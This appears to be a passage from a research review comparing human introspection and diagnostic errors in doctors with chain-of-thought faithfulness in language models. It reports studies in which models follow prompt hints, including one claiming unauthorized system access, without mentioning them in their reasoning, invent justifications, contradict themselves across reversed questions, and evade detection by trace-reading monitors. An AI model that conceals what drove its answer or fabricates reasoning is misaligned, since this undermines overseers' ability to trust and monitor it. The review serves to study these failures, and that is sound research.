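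Ericsson and Simon therefore accept that the errors occurred but attribute them to the questions. They also suggest a way to tell remembering from guessing. Someone who says "I broke the problem into parts" could be guessing. If the person immediately names the parts, and those parts fit other evidence about how the person solved the problem, the report is less likely to be a guess.

*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) compared what people reported during a decision-making task with what they reported afterwards. The reports given during the task contained more material and gave more insight into the intermediate steps. This supports Ericsson and Simon, although the fuller reports were not necessarily more accurate.

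Thinking aloud works less well for experts. Ericsson and Simon note that processes people repeat tend to become automatic, leaving few or no intermediate steps to report. For example, a dermatologist who has seen thousands of rashes may be able to report only the name of the disease.

A model writes its trace before its final answer, so the trace looks like thinking aloud. That comparison is good when the model needs the trace as working memory, but if the model already has the answer, the trace may be more like the shoppers' reasons.

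### What experts leave out

A doctor's explanation can be correct about the disease without describing how the doctor diagnosed it. Experts use summary concepts, such as "sepsis", which psychologists call *encapsulated* knowledge. Boshuizen and Schmidt, among others, compared what students and experts said as they worked through cases. The experts referred less to basic science and underlying mechanisms, according to a review by Schmidt and Mamede. Students even recalled more details of a case than experts did.

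Experts can still explain the mechanisms when asked. A dermatologist who tells a student why shingles hurts before it blisters correctly describes what happened in the patient's nerve, but may not have thought about the nerve when making the diagnosis.

Schmidt and Mamede also describe experiments in which students learned the features of a disease either with or without the mechanisms that produce them. After a delay, those who had learned the mechanisms diagnosed more accurately. Understanding the causes seems to connect the features in memory, which makes the disease easier to recognize later. A mechanism may therefore have contributed to a doctor's diagnosis even if the doctor never mentions it.

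### Asking a model the reverse question

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar misreports in models. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", and looked for ones that gave the same answer to both. Other researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace mentions it, but these questions had no added hints.

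In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. It wrote that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and that Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, in the southern hemisphere. It correctly answered no. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it should have answered yes by the same reasoning. Instead, it wrote that the two places are on different continents, so "south of" has no practical meaning, and answered no again. Each trace looks reasonable on its own, and a reader has to compare the two to see the contradiction.

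The pattern was systematic over 200 attempts at each question. The model answered no to the first question 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time, so its accuracy was 99% on the first and at most 37% on the second.

The full test used 4,834 pairs and 15 models, with ten attempts at each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
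- Across all the questions of that type, such as those about which book is longer, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points from an even split.
- The question it did worse on was one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Models that write a long trace before answering had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and their rates may differ. Among the models tested, newer ones were not always more faithful than their predecessors.

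The lowest rates are too small to rank the best models with confidence. In earlier versions of the study, the rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6%, and they fell when the researchers removed more ambiguous questions. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining data is ambiguous, which is more than DeepSeek-R1's rate.

Claude's rate of 0.04% is also low partly because the model was cautious. With a small thinking budget, it declined to commit to an answer at least once on 27% of questions. With the largest budget, it did so on only 6.5%, and its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. The researchers read the traces and found that in the longer ones the model sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no, where in the shorter ones it had admitted that it lacked information.

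Arcuschin and colleagues also found traces that refer to work the model never wrote out. One competition problem is to find all whole numbers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, showed that n = 1 works and tried a single example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. The final answer was correct, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model labelled the step invalid.

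### Swapping the order of answer and explanation

If a model's reasons produce its answer, it should matter whether they come before or after the answer. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models that read both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. They kept the instructions the same and changed only whether the model gave its answer before or after a short explanation. They measured accuracy under each order and how often the two orders produced the same answer.

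The table shows some of the results before any extra training. In the contradiction task, the model had to recognize when a picture contradicts a sentence. The score for this task is F1, which combines how many contradictions the model caught with how often it was right when it reported one. The other scores are accuracy.

| Model and task | Explanation first (%) | Answer first (%) | Same answer (%) |
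|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easy picture questions | 86.2 | 87.8 | 91.5 |
| Qwen, hard picture questions | 80.0 | 75.7 | 82.2 |
| LLaVA, hard picture questions | 65.7 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen, contradictions | 79.2 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| LLaVA, contradictions | 62.4 | 75.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen, caption fits first image | 71.5 | 42.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen, caption fits second image | 55.5 | 82.5 | 71.5 |
| LLaVA, caption fits second image | 0.8 | 0.8 | 98.7 |

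Neither order was better overall. On contradictions, explaining first helped Qwen a great deal and hurt LLaVA. The differences on the hard picture questions are less reliable because there were only 70 such questions, and Qwen's gain amounts to three of them.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of answering first. Across the two caption tasks, Qwen's answers differed between the two orders in about three cases out of ten, yet its accuracy was 63.5% when it explained first and 62.5% when it answered first. When it answered first, it was much more accurate if the second image was correct and much less accurate if the first was, as would be expected if it simply favoured the second image.

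Liang and colleagues treat agreement between the two orders as a sign that explanations are faithful, but this inference is doubtful. If an explanation affects the answer, writing it first should sometimes change the answer, which would lower the agreement. A model that ignores its explanations would give the same answer in both orders almost every time. LLaVA gave the same answer 98.7% of the time on the last task in the table because it nearly always chose the first image, which was wrong.

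Extra training on explanations raised Qwen's agreement on contradictions from 58.1% to 93.5%. However, Qwen had written those explanations after being given the correct label and asked to justify it, so the models became more consistent by learning from answer-first reasoning. Some of the earlier disagreement may also have been due to format, since models that explained first more often replied with something other than one of the options.

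*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning written before the answer with explanations written after it, using a more informative test of faithfulness. The researchers digitally removed one object, such as a backpack, from a picture and measured how much the probabilities of a model's answers shifted. They also checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a larger shift. Across eight models, explanations written after the answer fit this pattern better than reasoning written before it.

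Most people would expect the opposite. One possible reason for the result is that step-by-step reasoning describes much of the picture, including objects that don't affect the answer. The test also counts any mention of the object, even if the model doesn't give it as a reason. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that an explanation is less faithful because it comes after the answer.

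### Predicting a model from its explanations

An accurate explanation should also help people predict what the model will do next. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, it should also say that penguins can fly. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested this by showing people a model's explanation, asking them to predict the model's answers to related questions, and counting how often the predictions were right.

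On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, predictions of GPT-4's behaviour based on its explanations were right 81.1% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. Guessing would give about 50%. The researchers had expected reasoning first to do better, but found no clear difference on this task or on a second one. They also found almost no correlation between how plausible people found an explanation and how well it predicted the model's behaviour, so finding a trace convincing is not a good reason to trust it.

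Hong and Roth (2026) used a different design in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* and got a different result. A judge model predicted how three smaller models would answer a second question about the same passage, first without an explanation and then with one. Step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.

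Much of that gain came from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. For example, a judge can learn from a trace that the passage never mentions a certain office, and correctly expect any competent model to notice this too. Only the remaining 6 points or so look specific to Llama-3.

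### How an early leaning shapes the trace

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly a model leaned towards an answer before it wrote a trace, and then looked at what the trace did with that leaning. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions. For each question, they read off the probability p that the model gave to each of the n options without any reasoning, and calculated the normalized entropy:

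H = −(1 / log n) × Σ p log p

H is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly across all options. With four options, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an H of 0.12, a strong leaning, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92, a weak one.

When the models initially leaned strongly towards an answer, they wrote shorter traces, devoted a larger share of each trace to that answer, and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. The traces were also more likely to end up supporting the original answer. The models tended to keep strongly favoured answers even when they were wrong. Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias in people. The models in this study reasoned in a single pass, so the results may not apply to newer models that reconsider as they go, or that fill long traces with performative reasoning.

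A strong leaning also made the models less responsive to reasoning they had not written. Wan and colleagues gave one model another model's trace, which argued for a different answer from the first model's. On commonsense questions, Mistral-7B followed the other model's trace 83% of the time when its own leaning was weak, but only 51% when it was strong. This is better evidence than the correlations because the model's leaning could not have shaped a trace that another model wrote.

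Some researchers have treated a model's reasoning as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer with and without a reasoning trace. Wan and colleagues found that an unchanged answer is a poor indicator of unfaithfulness. Unchanged answers were most common when the model leaned strongly towards an answer, but answers that its own trace did not support were more common when it leaned weakly. A monitor that flagged every unchanged answer would therefore miss many of these unsupported answers.

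Wan and colleagues use "faithful" narrowly, to mean that the model's answer matches the one its trace supports. A trace can support the answer and still be wrong about how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning can also be unfaithful even when it influences the answer.

### From a contradiction to its cause

Contradictory answers to a pair of questions show that something is wrong with a model's reasoning, but not what produced either answer. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models leaned towards yes or no first and then found arguments to fit. But the wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls. A model that recalls one release date for a film in the first question and a different one in the second could contradict itself even if its written reasoning shows how it reached each answer.

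Differences in what the models recalled cannot explain every case. In a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the models cited the same facts both times and changed only the argument, as Gemini did with the river and the salt flat. In another 52%, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models chose those facts to suit the answer, because the facts were right in one version and wrong in the other. This is weak evidence, since the test selects pairs in which the model does well on one version and badly on the other. Their probes are better evidence, because they could partly read the lean from the activations before the reasoning began.

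The same difficulty affects the experiments on people. The word cues doubled the number of target answers, so about half of the students who gave a target answer after seeing the cue would have given it anyway. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been right about the cause of the answer, but the experiment can't show which students were right.

A model can also pass the test when its trace misstates how it got the answer. For example, a model might have memorised that the salt flat is south of the river and made up the argument about hemispheres afterwards. It would still answer no to one question and yes to the other, and so pass.

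## Experiments that supply an answer in advance

To test what causes an answer, researchers can give a doctor or a model a conclusion in advance, often a wrong one, and compare the answers with those given without it. If nothing else differs, the suggestion must have caused any systematic change in the answers. The researchers can then check whether the stated reasons changed too, and whether they include the suggestion.

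### A wrong diagnosis on arrival

Patients often arrive at hospital with a diagnosis that someone else has suggested. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, recreated this with a patient simulator, a mannequin that breathes, has a pulse and speaks with the voice of a doctor in another room. The simulated patient had chest pain and shortness of breath from a heart attack, and began by saying that a family doctor had told them to go to hospital immediately. Some participants heard only that the family doctor had called it an emergency, while others heard that the family doctor had called it a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The rest of the script was the same.

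Of the 21 physicians who heard no diagnosis, 20 recognized the heart attack. Of the 23 who heard the wrong diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, 15 recognized the heart attack, even though they had five minutes for the assessment instead of four. Six repeated the suggestion and two gave some other diagnosis. The effect on medical students was much larger. Without a suggestion, 48 of 52 were right, but after hearing the wrong diagnosis, only 14 of 52 were right and 31 repeated it.

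The researchers planned to recruit about 80 physicians but stopped at 44 because the difference had already crossed a threshold set in advance. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to overestimate effects. The student trial ran to its full size, so it is stronger evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead.

The suggestion also changed what the physicians did. Those who had heard about a clot more often ordered a D-dimer test, which helps detect clots (12 of 23, against 3 of 18), and more often examined the patient's legs, where such clots often form (8 of 23, against 1 of 20). They gave nitroglycerine, a heart drug, less often. Both groups asked a similar number of questions. A colleague reading the notes would find tests that fit the diagnosis and might not realize that the family doctor's remark had prompted them.

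Six of the eight physicians who got the diagnosis wrong had ordered a full electrocardiogram, a routine test that would probably have revealed the heart attack. Only 14 of the 38 students who got it wrong had ordered one.

Lack of knowledge does not explain the students' errors. In a questionnaire before the exercise, students who later got the answer wrong knew the symptoms of a heart attack as well as those who got it right. The successful students asked more about the pain, especially what it felt like and whether it spread. Students who had listed these features as typical symptoms were no more likely to ask about them than students who had not.

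### Suggestions in written cases

Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) found no such effect on accuracy in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*. They gave medical interns (students in the hospital part of their training) six cases written as referral letters from a family doctor. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a wrong one, and two only named the main complaint. The 39 interns in the analysis scored 57% with a correct suggestion, 51% with a wrong one and 46% with none. The differences in accuracy, confidence and time were not statistically significant.

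The interns did name fewer possible diagnoses when the letter suggested one. They listed an average of 1.85 without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. However, the researchers asked for these lists only after the interns had diagnosed all six cases, so the lists may not show what the interns had in mind while diagnosing each case.

Results also varied widely between cases. When the patient had a twisted ovary, 2 of 12 interns made the correct diagnosis without a suggestion, and 6 of 12 did when it was suggested to them. When the patient had heart failure, all 12 interns without a suggestion made the correct diagnosis, but only 11 of 16 did when it was suggested. With so few answers per case, these differences could be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

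*Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) describes a third experiment, in which 38 residents read eight written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis above it. They had 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree with the suggestion. They accepted 80% of the correct suggestions. The paper says they accepted 52% of the wrong ones, but the scores it reports work out at about 41%.

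Either figure is high, given that similar doctors could solve these cases. In a pilot, 15 participants had the same 75 seconds but wrote their own diagnoses without seeing a suggestion. They correctly diagnosed about 82% of the cases that later carried wrong suggestions. The residents also had more experience with the wrongly suggested diseases than with the correctly suggested ones, so unfamiliarity is not a good explanation for their errors. They did not become more trusting after four correct suggestions in a row, or more suspicious after four wrong ones.

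### Lists of possible diagnoses

A suggestion can help if it contains several possibilities. In Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues' *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014), 297 general practitioners (GPs) each diagnosed nine computer-simulated patients by requesting information from a researcher over the phone. One group received no help. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. A third group submitted a diagnosis and then saw a list of the diseases that their questions had not ruled out.

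The GPs without help were right 63% of the time, those with early lists 69%, and those with late lists 65%. The researchers report the benefit of early lists as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

0.69 / 0.31 = 2.23 with an early list

0.63 / 0.37 = 1.70 without help

2.23 / 1.70 = 1.31

The 95% confidence interval around this ratio runs from 1.03 to 1.66, so the benefit could be very small. For late lists, the ratio was 1.10, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.37, which includes 1 (no effect). The trial supports early lists over no list, but because the two intervals overlap a great deal, it is only weak evidence that early lists are better than late ones.

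The early lists averaged 17 entries and always included the correct diagnosis, so they reminded GPs of the right answer without singling it out. A real support system would sometimes omit the correct diagnosis, and this trial did not test what would happen then.

Some of the same researchers later tried to find out why early lists help. In Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues' *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022), family doctors read a short description of a patient, gave a first diagnosis, rated their certainty, and then received more information. In the first of three experiments, 194 doctors changed their diagnosis 50% of the time when they saw a list of suggested diagnoses before the extra information and 47% of the time when they did not. The difference was not significant.

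The doctors' own certainty had a more consistent effect. Across the experiments, those who were more certain of their first diagnosis asked for less information, took ambiguous findings as stronger support for it, and changed it less often. Wan and colleagues reported that language models similarly gave fewer reasons against an answer they already leaned towards.

A list can even strengthen a first guess. In the third experiment, doctors changed their diagnosis in 9.4% of cases when the list included the most likely disease, in 18.9% when the researchers had removed it, and in 18.0% when there was no list. Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that doctors who find their own diagnosis on a list may take it as confirmation.

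### How a diagnosis changes what doctors see

A suggested diagnosis can also change the findings doctors report, and those findings later serve as the reasons for the diagnosis. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) showed radiologists difficult X-rays from patients who either had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, or were healthy. They attached fictitious patient histories, so the same film sometimes came with a history suggesting the disease and sometimes with a normal one. The histories affected both the radiologists' diagnoses and their ratings of which features were present on the film.

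Doctors can overlook plainly visible signs when nothing directs them to look. *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* (2000) reports an experiment with photographs of patients' heads and shoulders, mostly from textbooks. Students and experts both became about 20% more accurate when someone described the key features in words, even though the pictures showed them. They also reported seeing more of these features when they had the correct diagnosis, so a suggestion can lead a doctor to notice something real.

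LeBlanc's *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis* (1996) found that novices who had a disease in mind reported more of its features than novices who did not, regardless of how strongly they believed in the diagnosis. LeBlanc continued this work with Norman and Brooks in *Effect of a Diagnostic Suggestion on Diagnostic Accuracy and Identification of Clinical Features* (2001) and *Believing is seeing* (2002). Kourtidis and colleagues cite both later papers as evidence that doctors distort information in favour of their hypotheses.

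Hannah and Brooks (2006) found these effects in a laboratory version of the task, even with unambiguous items, explicit rules and no time pressure. People first rated how likely an item was to belong to a suggested category and then classified it. The rating alone biased them towards that category.

A doctor who expects shingles might therefore describe an ambiguous patch of skin as "grouped blisters". The doctor would believe the description, and it would support the diagnosis. A reader of the notes would need to see the skin, or a photograph of it, to know whether the description was accurate.

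### Why the medical results differ

Staal and colleagues suggest that the interns in their study resisted wrong suggestions because beginners rely more on slow analysis than on recognition. Meyer and colleagues' results are evidence against this, since the students in their study were misled far more often than the physicians.

The way doctors got their information is a more likely explanation. The referral letters gave every intern the same facts, including the ones that contradicted the suggestion. In the simulator, participants had to ask for the facts, and a participant who thought of a clot could easily fail to ask whether the pain spread. But this cannot explain why van den Berge and colleagues' residents, who also had complete written cases, accepted so many wrong suggestions. However, they had less time and only had to agree or disagree, which is easier than producing a diagnosis.

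Lists probably helped in one study and not in the other because of when the doctors committed to a diagnosis. Kostopoulou and colleagues' early group saw the list before giving any diagnosis. Kourtidis and colleagues had doctors write down a diagnosis first, and they acknowledge that this may have made the doctors less willing to change it. The scenarios in that study were also shorter, with much less information for the doctors to request.

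A recently seen patient can also suggest a diagnosis, but the evidence is mixed. Caddick and colleagues describe trainees who repeated an earlier patient's diagnosis, while Staal, Alsma and colleagues found no such bias overall.

### Hints in a model's prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced a similar test for language models in 2023. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

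In 2025 Anthropic applied this test to its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to DeepSeek-R1, two models that write long reasoning traces. Some hints were ordinary, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system and that the correct answer was A. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

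Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity was not the reason for these omissions. Models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems to improve its traces. The theory was that a model that relies more on its trace will report more of its reasoning there. The rate at which Claude mentioned hints rose at first but levelled off at 28% on general examination questions and 20% on graduate-level science.

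In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, yet in most test settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of traces. They often made up a justification instead. In Anthropic's example, the model must choose which of red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity increases the risk of cancer. After a hint that points to fish, it argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint.

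These results show that a trace can omit something that decided the answer. They are weaker evidence on whether a model could hide a plan that it had to work out in writing, because the questions did not require a trace. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, and also that it tested only a few models and used artificial hints. A change of answer is also imperfect evidence that the model used the hint, particularly when the hint is correct, because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second attempt for unrelated reasons.

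### Three tests on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. They treated the models as black boxes, so they could only compare prompts with replies. Without interference, the models scored between 86% and 92%.

The first test checked whether the models' answers depended on the evidence they cited. Each model gave its answer and up to five reasoning steps, and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Blacking out a passage changed the answer only about 10% of the time and, on average, was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Afolabi and colleagues think this probably means that the stated reasons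 were often not the real ones.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A medical case usually contains several clues to the same disease. If someone deletes the burning pain from a description of shingles, the blisters along one strip of skin remain, and a careful doctor would still give the same diagnosis. The comparison between corrected and spoiled answers is also weak, because each model initially answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly. For two of the three models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

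In the second test, the researchers put three worked examples before each question, all with B as the correct answer. A model influenced by this pattern would choose B too often. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the pattern, which is to be expected given how little it affected the answers.

The third test added a hint stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models followed it in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude referred to the hint in 51% of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Claude still followed the wrong hint 80% of the time, so a model that mentions using a hint is not necessarily less likely to follow a wrong one.

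A model may reasonably rely on a hint in its instructions about which answer is correct. But its explanation should then mention the hint, because otherwise a patient who reads a medical argument for the wrong disease cannot tell that it started from a hint someone else supplied.

### Reading the effect of a hint from activations

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested whether a probe could detect the influence of a hint when the trace does not mention it. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and hints of three kinds: an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, and a label in the question's formatting. They compared each model's answers with and without the hint and sorted them into three main groups:

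- Motivated: the model switched to the hinted option.
- Resistant: the model kept its original answer, which differed from the hint.
- Aligned: the model's original answer already matched the hint, and it kept that answer.

The final answer doesn't distinguish motivated cases from aligned ones, because the model gives the hinted answer in both. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed the cases in which the trace mentioned the hint, and trained probes to classify the rest as motivated or aligned. They compared the probes with a monitor, GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the whole trace and the answer.

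A probe applied before the model had written anything did about as well as the monitor after it had read everything the model wrote. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than the monitor, though only slightly for one of the models. In a harder test that also included the resistant cases, the early probes reached AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82, which is well above guessing but would still produce many errors.

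The comparison puts the monitor at a disadvantage, because it is a small model and the researchers had removed the cases it could have caught most easily. The probe may also have had a simpler task than its name suggests. If a model already leans towards an answer before it writes, a probe could separate many motivated cases from aligned ones just by detecting whether the hint matched that leaning. A monitor could get similar information without a probe by removing the hint and asking the model the question again.

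Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. In one model, on questions with four options, probes at the best layer were 99% accurate at the start of the trace. In the middle of the trace, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose again to 95% near the end. The hint seems to become prominent again as the model prepares its answer. But probes could often identify the hinted option even when the model did not choose it, so finding the hint in the activations does not prove that it affected the answer.

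### Pushing a model towards an answer

A hint is visible in the prompt, and a model can accept or reject it. Cox and colleagues supplied an answer more directly, by changing the model's activations. They calculated w, the direction that their probe reads, from 500 questions per task and tested it on another 500. The four tasks were spotting anachronisms (such as an iPhone in a Second World War battle), drawing conclusions about the order of objects, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

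The table shows results for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the largest of the five models. The last two columns show how often its answer changed when the researchers replaced the trace with an ellipsis or with a misleading argument. They tested this on 50 questions per task that the model had originally answered correctly.

| Task | Probe AUC before the trace | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) | Changed by ellipsis (%) | Changed by misleading trace (%) |
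|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 2 | 70 |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4 | 89.6 | 20 | 38 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0 | 18 |
| Sport | 0.956 | 77.8 | 89.0 | 52 | 54 |

The model hardly needed its trace to answer anachronism or social questions. A misleading trace usually changed its answers on anachronisms but seldom on social questions. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but open to revision. On sport questions, the probe predicted the final answer very well, yet the answer changed more than half the time without the trace, which is a reason not to rely on the probe alone.

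To push a model towards an answer, the researchers added a multiple of w to its activations at one layer, for every token it wrote:

new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers increased the size of α from 2 to 20, stopping earlier if the model no longer produced readable answers. They used questions the model had answered correctly, so every flipped answer was wrong.

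For comparison, the researchers pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. A strong enough push in any direction disrupts a model, and a model that answers yes-or-no questions at random will change its answer about half the time. The share of answers changed by random pushes did level off near 50%. Pushing along w changed more answers in every pairing of model and task, and the gap was widest for the two largest models, whose answers changed less under random pushes.

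The direction may represent a general concept rather than "yes" or "no". When Cox and colleagues looked up the words closest to it, they tended to find general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. The model may form an impression that something is impossible before it writes, and that may be enough to settle the answer.

### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

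When a push produced a wrong answer, the model still had to write reasoning for it. Cox and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, check whether each trace contained false premises and whether its conclusion followed from the premises.

In one example of confabulation, or inventing a premise, the model was told that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament and asked whether Ada could have come first. When pushed towards "yes", it restated that Mel finished above Ada, then wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel". Its conclusion followed from that invented premise. In an example of non-entailment, where the conclusion does not follow from the premises, the model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit at a stall and asked whether that was plausible. When pushed towards "no", it repeated that limes were the cheapest but answered that the statement was implausible.

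In the shingles case, a confabulated note would describe the patient as having had no earlier outbreaks when the record lists three. A note with a non-entailed conclusion would list the three outbreaks correctly but still give shingles as the diagnosis, without explaining why the outbreaks did not matter.

Many traces had both faults, a combination Cox and colleagues call hallucination. To check GPT-5-mini's consistency, they had it judge 200 traces twice, and it gave 163 of them the same label both times. In the first round, it found both faults in 108 traces, confabulation alone in 47 and non-entailment alone in 40. It labelled the other five sound, which must be a mistake, since true premises and valid logic cannot lead to a wrong answer. Traces with both faults became more common as the pushes got stronger, so in many of them the pushes probably disrupted the model rather than leading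 it to justify an answer.

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation suggests the model's ability to reason is intact, because a disrupted model would be unlikely to choose exactly the false premise that would support its answer. They also argue that non-entailment suggests the push can change the answer without first changing the argument. This second point is less secure, because the push continued while the model wrote its final answer and may simply have made the word "no" more likely at that moment. The researchers could test this by stopping the push just before the answer, but they leave that to future work.

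The experiment shows that models can produce these faults, but not how often they do so without intervention. It also used small, older models and yes-or-no questions. When Cox and colleagues repeated it on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probes were much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and pushing along w had almost no effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer in the trace. The method may also be unsuited to these models, since pushing failed even on anachronisms, where the probe still worked well.

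### What doctors and models do with a wrong lead

A wrong suggestion can distort both the answers and the reasons that doctors and models give. If a fictitious patient history leads a radiologist to report signs that are not on the film, those signs are false premises that support the diagnosis, much like a model's confabulation. The radiologist probably believes the report, but researchers do not know whether a model that writes a false premise, such as that Ada finished above Mel, has any comparable belief.

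The models in Afolabi and colleagues' study followed wrong suggestions far more often than Meyer and colleagues' physicians did, but the two rates are not comparable. The physicians heard a second-hand opinion from a patient, while the models read a flat statement that one option was correct.

None of these medical experiments measured whether doctors would admit to using the suggestion. The closest human figure comes from Maier's two-cord experiment, where fewer than a third of those who solved the problem after the hint mentioned it. That is in the same range as the 25% and 39% that Anthropic found for models. However, people in Maier's experiment may not have noticed the hint, whereas a model's hint is part of the text it processes.

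In the simulator, a wrong suggestion also affected which evidence the doctors collected. The models had all their evidence in the prompt, so a hint could only change how they used it. An AI agent that has to search files or run tests before it answers is more like the doctors, and a wrong lead could affect what it looks for as well as what it writes.

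## Reviews of mistakes in diagnosis and in model reasoning

Experiments with wrong suggestions show that an early answer can mislead doctors and models, but researchers designed those experiments to produce errors. To learn which mistakes happen in ordinary work, researchers review finished cases and try to reconstruct what went wrong. These reviews are better at identifying which errors occur than what caused them.

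### One hundred diagnostic errors

*Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors at five academic hospitals, all involving internists, who specialize in adult medicine. The researchers found the cases through voluntary reports, quality checks and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. They then read the records and, where they could, interviewed the doctors. Ninety of the errors involved injury to the patient, including 33 deaths.

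Most errors had several causes. Seven were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 contributing factors, almost six per case. Organizational problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and faults in the doctors' thinking contributed to 74%. The most common single cause was premature closure, here meaning that the doctor stopped considering reasonable alternatives. Missing or faulty knowledge was uncommon.

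Every case in this review was an error, so the review cannot show whether premature closure makes errors more likely. A doctor who recognizes shingles at a glance and considers nothing else has closed prematurely by this definition, but will usually be right. The reviewers also knew that each diagnosis had failed, which makes faults easier to see.

### Faults in ordinary cases

*Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012) included cases that went well. Four recently retired internists reviewed the records of 247 patients with breathlessness in five Dutch hospitals. A fault was anything in the diagnostic process that contributed to an error or could have, such as leaving out an important test. The reviewers found at least one fault in 163 cases (66%), but a wrong, missed or delayed diagnosis in only 34 (13.8%). PSNet,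 a US patient safety website, gives 10% to 15% as the typical estimate of the diagnostic error rate in clinical practice.

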